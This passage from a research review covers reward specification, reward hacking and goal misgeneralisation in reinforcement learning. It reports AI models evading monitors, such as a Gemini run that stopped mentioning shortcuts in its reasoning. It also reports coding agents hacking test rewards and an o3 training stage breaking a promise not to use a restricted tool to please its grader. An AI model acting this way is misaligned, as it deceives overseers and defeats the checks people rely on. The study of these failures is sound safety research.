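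0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.05) ≈ 0.15,

so the agent receives a reward of 0.15 instead of 1. The machine can also record preconditions. If someone has to unlock the drawer first, a false report of "open" cannot complete the task while the machine's state is still "locked".

This method relies on error rates measured on runs collected before training. If the agent finds a position from which the detector is always wrong, the method treats the repeated false reports as independent evidence, and its estimated probability of success rises towards 1.

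Current detectors make errors this large. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grip a drawer's handle, so the drawer stayed closed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model trained on robotics data, still gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), an agent trained on a drawer task with a learned reward model received large predicted rewards, but its true return was close to zero.

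### Penalties that depend on a monitor

A penalty for unsafe behaviour also needs a label, and the agent may be able to influence it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In the simplest case, let g be the extra reward from a violation, q the chance of detection and c the penalty. The violation pays if

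g > q · c.

The penalty only enforces G ¬detected, although the designer wants G ¬violation. Suppose a violation gains the agent g = 1 and being caught carries a penalty of c = 10. An agent that the monitor catches half the time loses 4 on average by violating the rule. If it learns to hide well enough to be caught only 5% of the time, it gains 0.5 on average. More training can therefore make the agent less safe, as Baum argues. A better monitor raises the detection probability q again, but the agent then gains from learning to evade the new monitor too.

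Google observed a related effect in a language model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts it took. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

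- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the model would have taken about four times as many shortcuts it didn't mention at the end of the run as at the start. The number it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, far less than the drop in vocabulary suggests.

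In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of a production model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

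### A boat that never finishes the race

In the computer game CoastRunners, the player steers a boat around a course and scores points by hitting targets. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was this score. The agent's designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

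The designers wanted F finish ("eventually finish"), a liveness property, but the reward had no term for it. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, like the bonus for a checkpoint that a robot can enter repeatedly.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) was an early attempt to study such failures systematically. It used nine faulty rewards in four environments and sorted the faults into three kinds:

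- A misweighted reward has the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- An ontological error measures the right idea by the wrong quantity, such as the average speed of traffic instead of the average journey time.
- An error of scope measures the right quantity in only part of the environment.

The researchers trained agents of different sizes on each faulty reward and also measured the true reward. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the neural network was large enough, and the true reward dropped.

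In one example, a car had to join a busy motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because joining slowed everyone else down. For instance, if 19 cars drive at 25 metres per second while the last one stands still, the average is 23.75. If the car joins and all 20 slow to 22, the average drops to 22. The stopped car never arrives, so the faulty reward again made the agent fail the liveness part of the task.

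### What an unhackable reward would require

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward that the agent actually receives. Write J(π) for a policy's true expected return and J̃(π) for its return under the proxy. The proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if no two policies π and π′ in the set satisfy

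J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

An agent that improves its proxy return can then never lower its true return.

This is a very strong condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem: if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two unhackable, non-trivial rewards rank all the policies in the set identically. A reward is non-trivial if it doesn't give every policy the same return. The set of all policies that may act at random contains an open set, roughly because one can change such a policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction.

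The reason is that a discounted return is a linear function of how often the agent visits each place. Suppose there are three places. The true reward is 1 per visit to A or B, while the proxy pays 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Place C pays nothing under either. If a policy moves one discounted visit away from B and gives 0.95 of it to A and the remaining 0.05 to C, the returns change as follows:

proxy: 0.95 − 0.9 = +0.05

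true: 0.95 − 1 = −0.05

So the proxy is hackable, although it looks almost right. Some small exchange of this kind exists for any proxy that ranks the policies differently.

The exchange may be impossible if the agent can choose from only a few policies. Suppose γ = 0.9, so that each policy makes ten discounted visits in total, and the agent must make them all in one place. The true returns for A, B and C are 10, 10 and 0, and the proxy returns are 10, 9 and 0. No policy has a higher true return but a lower proxy return than another, so the proxy is unhackable on this set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which guarantees that such a proxy exists for every finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line.

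Faithfulness is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the policies with the highest return. The random-end scheme is faithful to the patrol task, but at ζ = 0.99 it gives a score near 1 to the robot that rarely takes the landing but is certain to fall eventually. Another robot tosses a coin at the start and then either patrols by the hall forever or stays in room 1. It scores 0.5 but succeeds half the time. An agent can therefore raise its score while getting worse at the task.

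Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a given reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy that ranks two bad policies in the wrong order may still be acceptable under this definition. But the boat's score is hackable if the reference is human players who finish the race and the score correlates with finishing among them.

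### Tests passed at the end of a task

Language models that work as programming agents often train on a reward from automated tests. The agent receives a set of program files and a description of a fault, and it earns 1 if the tests pass when it has finished. As a formula on finite runs, this is

F(last ∧ pass),

where "last" is true only at the final step. Two runs that end with the same files earn the same reward. The agent may have found the fault, copied a repair from the internet or broken into another system to get the answer. The reward leaves the conduct on the way unspecified, so this is a task without a safety clause. A designer could add G ¬copied, but would need a detector for copying and another clause for every other forbidden act.

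The reward for the final state can also be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a wrong solution passes the tests, from false negatives, where a correct one fails. Training then reinforces wrong behaviour in the first case and penalises correct behaviour in the second. A false positive can arise by accident, for example because the tests don't cover some case, but in reward hacking the agent actively looks for one.

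Frontier models do this often. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined how such models attempt programming tasks with hidden tests. Nearly every model tried to hack the reward, and the attempts recurred across tasks, even though the researchers had secured the environment against them. Some models recognised that they were in an isolated test environment and continued anyway. The researchers looked for difficult tasks, where an honest solution is hard to find, so the rate may be lower in routine work. The attempts also did not necessarily succeed.

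*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the result instead of the attempt. Each task has a written specification and visible tests that check its features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. An agent that passes 100% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap remained.

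Smaller models had larger gaps, but in the 2022 experiments the larger networks exploited the faulty rewards. The two results may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. A model can fail the hidden tests because it wrote code only to satisfy the visible ones, or because it tried to build the whole system and lacked the skill. The gap includes both kinds of failure, and lack of skill is more common in small models. The gap also misses an agent that obtains a fully working solution by forbidden means.

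### Whether formal specifications reduce these failures

Supporters of formal specifications can point to the boat example, where circling in the lagoon forever would earn nothing under a faithful reward for F finish. They can also cite Bayat and colleagues' results, in which the later steps added almost no errors once the formula was right. Among the correctly translated robot instructions that their software could handle, it found a controller for 97.3%, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula.

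Critics reply that the errors have only moved to an earlier step, since the best model mistranslated more than half of the robot instructions. Programming tests strengthen this objection. A test suite is already a formal specification in the sense that a machine decides exactly whether a solution passes, and a reward of 1 for passing accurately reflects the tests. The agents in *Coding or Cheating?* still tried to pass the tests without solving the task.

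Formal specifications prevent one kind of failure, in which the designer knows the right property but adds up rewards in a way that favours something else. They don't supply a clause the designer forgot or correct a faulty detector. If the formula is wrong, a reward that matches it faithfully makes matters worse in one respect, because the agent pursues the wrong goal as reliably as it would have pursued the right one.

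Moving an error into a formula can still be worthwhile, because formulas are easier to test than sums of rewards. A designer can write down a few good and bad runs and check which of them satisfy the formula. A run in which the patrol robot falls at step 5 and then rides the lift back up would expose a missing G in G ¬stairs before training starts. This test does not catch errors in the labels. If the detector misses the fall, the run gets the same labels as a run without one, so the designer has to compare the detector's reports with what actually happened.

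## When the reward is right and the learned behaviour is not

Even with the right formula, exact labels and a faithful reward, training can produce an agent that fails its task. Faithfulness concerns the policies with the highest return over whole runs, but training cuts runs short, uses a limited set of environments, and changes the agent only through the rewards it receives.

### Episodes that stop too early

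The patrol robot's task never ends, but its training episodes have to. Suppose the robot earns 1 for entering the room it did not visit last. On the original floor, this reward is faithful when the return is the average reward. Now suppose every episode stops after 100 steps, and the robot learns to maximise its total reward per episode. Let V(n) be the highest expected total when the robot is in a room with n steps left. Then, for n of at least 2,

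V(n) = max{ 0.99 · (1 + V(n − 1)), 1 + V(n − 2) },

where the first value is for crossing by the landing and the second for crossing by the hall. The landing is better whenever 69 or fewer steps are left, because a fall then costs little future reward. The best policy therefore uses the hall for 32 steps and the landing for the other 68. It earns 65 per episode, compared with 50 for using only the hall, but it falls in about half of all episodes. Longer episodes don't remove the switch to the landing, which still comes about 69 steps before the end.

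If the deadline is part of the task, this behaviour is correct, and the agent needs to observe how much time is left. If the time limit only makes training more convenient, the algorithm should not treat it as the end of the task. Algorithms based on the Bellman equation move their estimate of a state's value towards r + γV(s′). After a true ending, such as a fall, no more reward follows, so the target is just r. After a time-out, the run could have continued, so the target should still include γV(s′).

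Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how confusing the two changes the learned policy. In their grid, an agent earns 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite one, and each move costs 1. Episodes start in a random cell and stop after three steps. If the algorithm treats time-outs as true endings, about a third of the updates away from the goals leave out the future, so the estimates there settle near

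V = −1 + ⅔ · 0.99 · (highest V of a neighbouring cell).

Suppose a cell is two steps from the smaller goal and five from the larger one. By this formula, heading for the smaller goal is worth 11.5 and heading for the larger one 6.9. Without a time limit, the correct values are 17.8 and 43.1. In the experiment, the agent with the faulty updates headed for the closest goal, while the agent with the corrected updates headed for the larger one.

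### Safe in every episode, unsafe afterwards

A cut-off can also hide a failure. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of 300 steps. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance, and would have fallen if the episode had continued. Such a policy can satisfy "never fall" in every training episode and violate it moments after the cut-off. With the corrected updates, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

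The correction relies on estimates of what happens after the time limit, which the agent has to learn from other episodes. Suppose the patrol robot's battery lasts 500 steps, and every episode starts with a full battery and stops after 300 steps. A robot that never recharges then has a perfect record without ever having had a low battery. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states, which here means starting some episodes with a nearly empty battery.

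Test episodes without failures are also weak evidence about an endless run. A robot with a 0.0001 risk of falling at each step has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes of 300 steps each without a fall, but it is certain to fall eventually in an endless run.

### Two goals with the same reward

An agent can also do well in training because it has learned a different goal that happens to require the same behaviour there. In a new environment, the agent may then remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure.

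Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

In the training levels, a run satisfies F coin exactly when it satisfies F end. Any reward that is faithful to one formula there is also faithful to the other, so a better reward function could not have prevented the error, but different levels could have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further.

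In other games, agents learned other substitutes for the goal. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it nothing and delayed its rewards.

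### What later work found

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of each level also found coins elsewhere. How much the goal's position must vary in training depends on the environment, however. In a maze where the goal was always near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the region where it could appear quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

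It can be hard to tell whether an agent has learned any part of the intended goal, because an agent that runs to the end of a level picks up some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline, but notes that it may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The paper also reports that an agent that kept learning on the new levels, without any reward there, generalised to the correct goal.

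*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their highest regret across levels instead of maximising average return. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and what the agent earns there. Suppose the coin is worth a reward of 1 and is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end and misses those coins averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may produce this agent. But its regret is 1 in each of the unusual levels, so training that comes close to minimising the highest regret cannot produce it.

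The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the highest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random sampling, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If no available level separates the two goals, running to the end has zero regret on every level, so minimising regret does not correct it.

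### Agents that take a formula as input

Designers can vary the task as well as the environment. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained agents that receive an LTL formula as an instruction, with up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks. The formula changes as the agent makes progress. For example, F(a ∧ F b) becomes F b once a has happened. No agent can practise every task, so the researchers tested theirs on formulas that were absent from training.

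*DeepLTL* (2024) uses a Büchi automaton instead and gives the agent a sequence of steps that leads to acceptance. Its tests include randomly generated formulas, such as F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)), and more complex ones written for each environment. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent only the current step, which consists of labels to reach and labels to avoid. Its method, GenZ-LTL, treats the labels to avoid as a strict constraint, using the safety value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

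Guo and colleagues compared the three methods on unseen formulas that a finite run can satisfy. One environment was a grid of letters, and the other had a simulated robot moving between coloured zones. The success rates were:

| Unseen formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, four simpler formulas | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Letters, four more complex formulas | 24% | 76% | 95% |
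| Zones, four simpler formulas | 57% | 91% | 99% |
| Zones, four more complex formulas | 3–36% | 87% | 98% |

DeepLTL did worse when a formula required a longer sequence of steps than those it was trained on. GenZ-LTL avoids this problem because each step resembles one from training, however long the formula is.

LTL2Action cannot learn endless tasks, because it gives a reward when rewriting the task's formula reaches success, which never happens for an endless task. For the other methods, Guo and colleagues ran endless tasks for ten times the length of a training episode (10,000 steps in the zones). The table below gives the share of runs that violated the safety part of the task.

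| Task in the coloured zones | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | 39% | 7% |
| G F blue ∧ G F yellow ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬magenta | 38% | 3% |
| F G yellow ∧ G ¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) | 13% | 3% |

Even the lower failure rates matter for an endless task. If 7% of runs fail within 10,000 steps and the risk per step stays constant, about 52% will fail within 100,000 steps.

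### Steps that make later steps impossible

An agent that sees only the current step can complete it in a way that makes the rest of the task impossible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making all green zones disappear once the agent entered a purple one. On three tasks that required looking ahead, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49–65% of runs and DeepLTL in 78–89%. The paper's own method, StructLTL, describes each step by a short logical formula, such as a ∧ ¬c, and lets the agent take later steps into account. It succeeded in 92–94% of runs.

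They also trained agents in a simulated warehouse on combinations of at most two labels, such as carrying a crate in region B, then tested them on combinations of three. StructLTL succeeded in 77–97% of runs, depending on the task, while DeepLTL's success rate fell as low as 4%. For endless tasks, the researchers counted how many times the agent completed an accepting cycle in 1,000 steps, but a high count, like a high average reward, does not guarantee that the agent will keep succeeding.

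The automaton can also offer a step that the environment makes impossible. Guo and colleagues gave agents the task

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta)

in an environment where no blue and green zones overlapped. The magenta zone was farther away than the others, so the agents usually tried to reach blue and green together. Agents trained with the earlier methods got stuck, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a time limit. If a possible step merely takes a long time, such a limit can make the agent give up too soon.

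### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

In CoinRun, the agent learned to pursue something that correlated with the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more generally that agents need not come to value the reward itself. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

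The update rule of REINFORCE, a simple method of this kind, illustrates his point:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the neural network's weights, α is a small step size, and R is the return after the agent takes action a in state s. A high return makes the action more likely in similar states. R only scales the change to the weights, and the agent may have no internal representation of it. If a network moves right in every training level and then receives the reward for the coin, the update strengthens whatever made it move right.

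Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it does. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has strengthened its tendency to collect rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It might even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting updates could make it stop collecting rubbish.

Turner considers the objection that training selects agents with high rewards. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, and he points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing humans who care only about that. Theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy require the agent to explore thoroughly, and he argues that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

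### Replies to Turner

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replies that a sophisticated agent that chooses actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first agent over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is especially likely if the reward always differs slightly from the intended goal. For example, if a human rater approves 95% of honest reports and 99% of reports written to please, an agent that considers what the rater will approve has a small but steady advantage.

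This argument is much weaker if the reward is exactly right. If successful runs get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, an agent that pursues the task and one that pursues the reward can do equally well. Christiano considers such perfect agreement an extremely strong condition, and detector errors are enough to break it. Steve Byrnes points out that an agent may come to want task completion early on and then avoid exploring situations that would change what it wants. The goal it learns first can therefore matter even if pursuing reward would score slightly higher.

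Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes an objection by the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that plan. If an algorithm learns to predict rewards and then searches for the plan with the highest predicted total, it pursues predicted reward by design.

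Language models learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their reasoning about both from the start. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that an agent can pursue without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. It adds that the same assumptions make related goals plausible.

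### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When two goals lead to the same actions in training, behaviour there can't show which one a model has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the goals by changing what language models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one behaviour and a developer that preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the grader or the developer has more influence on the model's behaviour.

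They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. The model broke its promise at the following rates.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, developer wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developer wants completion |
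|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while comparisons without a grader changed little. This suggests the model did not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

Training on reward hacking had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b. Hacking alone would not have shown that the model pursued reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, explains that a model can learn a fixed habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader wants.

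In the online discussion *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader objects that safety training would probably have made the model favour its developer, and that it is odd for a company's leadership to have strong views on quotation marks. The second objection doesn't apply to the honesty test, but the first limits how far the results apply to released models. Højmark and colleagues also define reward seeking more broadly than Turner does. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader influence its behaviour, even if it wants approval only for some other purpose. Their results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase this influence, but they do not show that the model would give up its task to obtain a reward signal.

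### What this means for a safety or liveness reward

If Turner is right, a designer should ask which habits the reward strengthens in the situations that occur in training. A penalty for falling may teach the patrol robot to take the hall rather than to stay off the stairs. That habit becomes dangerous in a building where the hall leads to a staircase. The designer can fix this by training the robot in buildings where taking the hall does not keep it off the stairs. Habits can help with liveness, because a robot that has learned to patrol may continue after the rewards stop.

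If the agent instead learns to pursue reward, its good behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to detect. It may stay off the stairs only where it expects a detector, and it may stop patrolling when nobody counts its visits. More varied training is a weaker remedy for this problem. Randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the end lost reward in those levels, but an agent that correctly predicts what the grader rewards loses none, however varied the levels are. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing such an agent's misbehaviour may only teach it more about what the grader rewards, and they recommend checking models for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

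A correct shield that the robot cannot disable would protect the safety part of the task in either case, but the liveness part would still depend on what the robot has learned.
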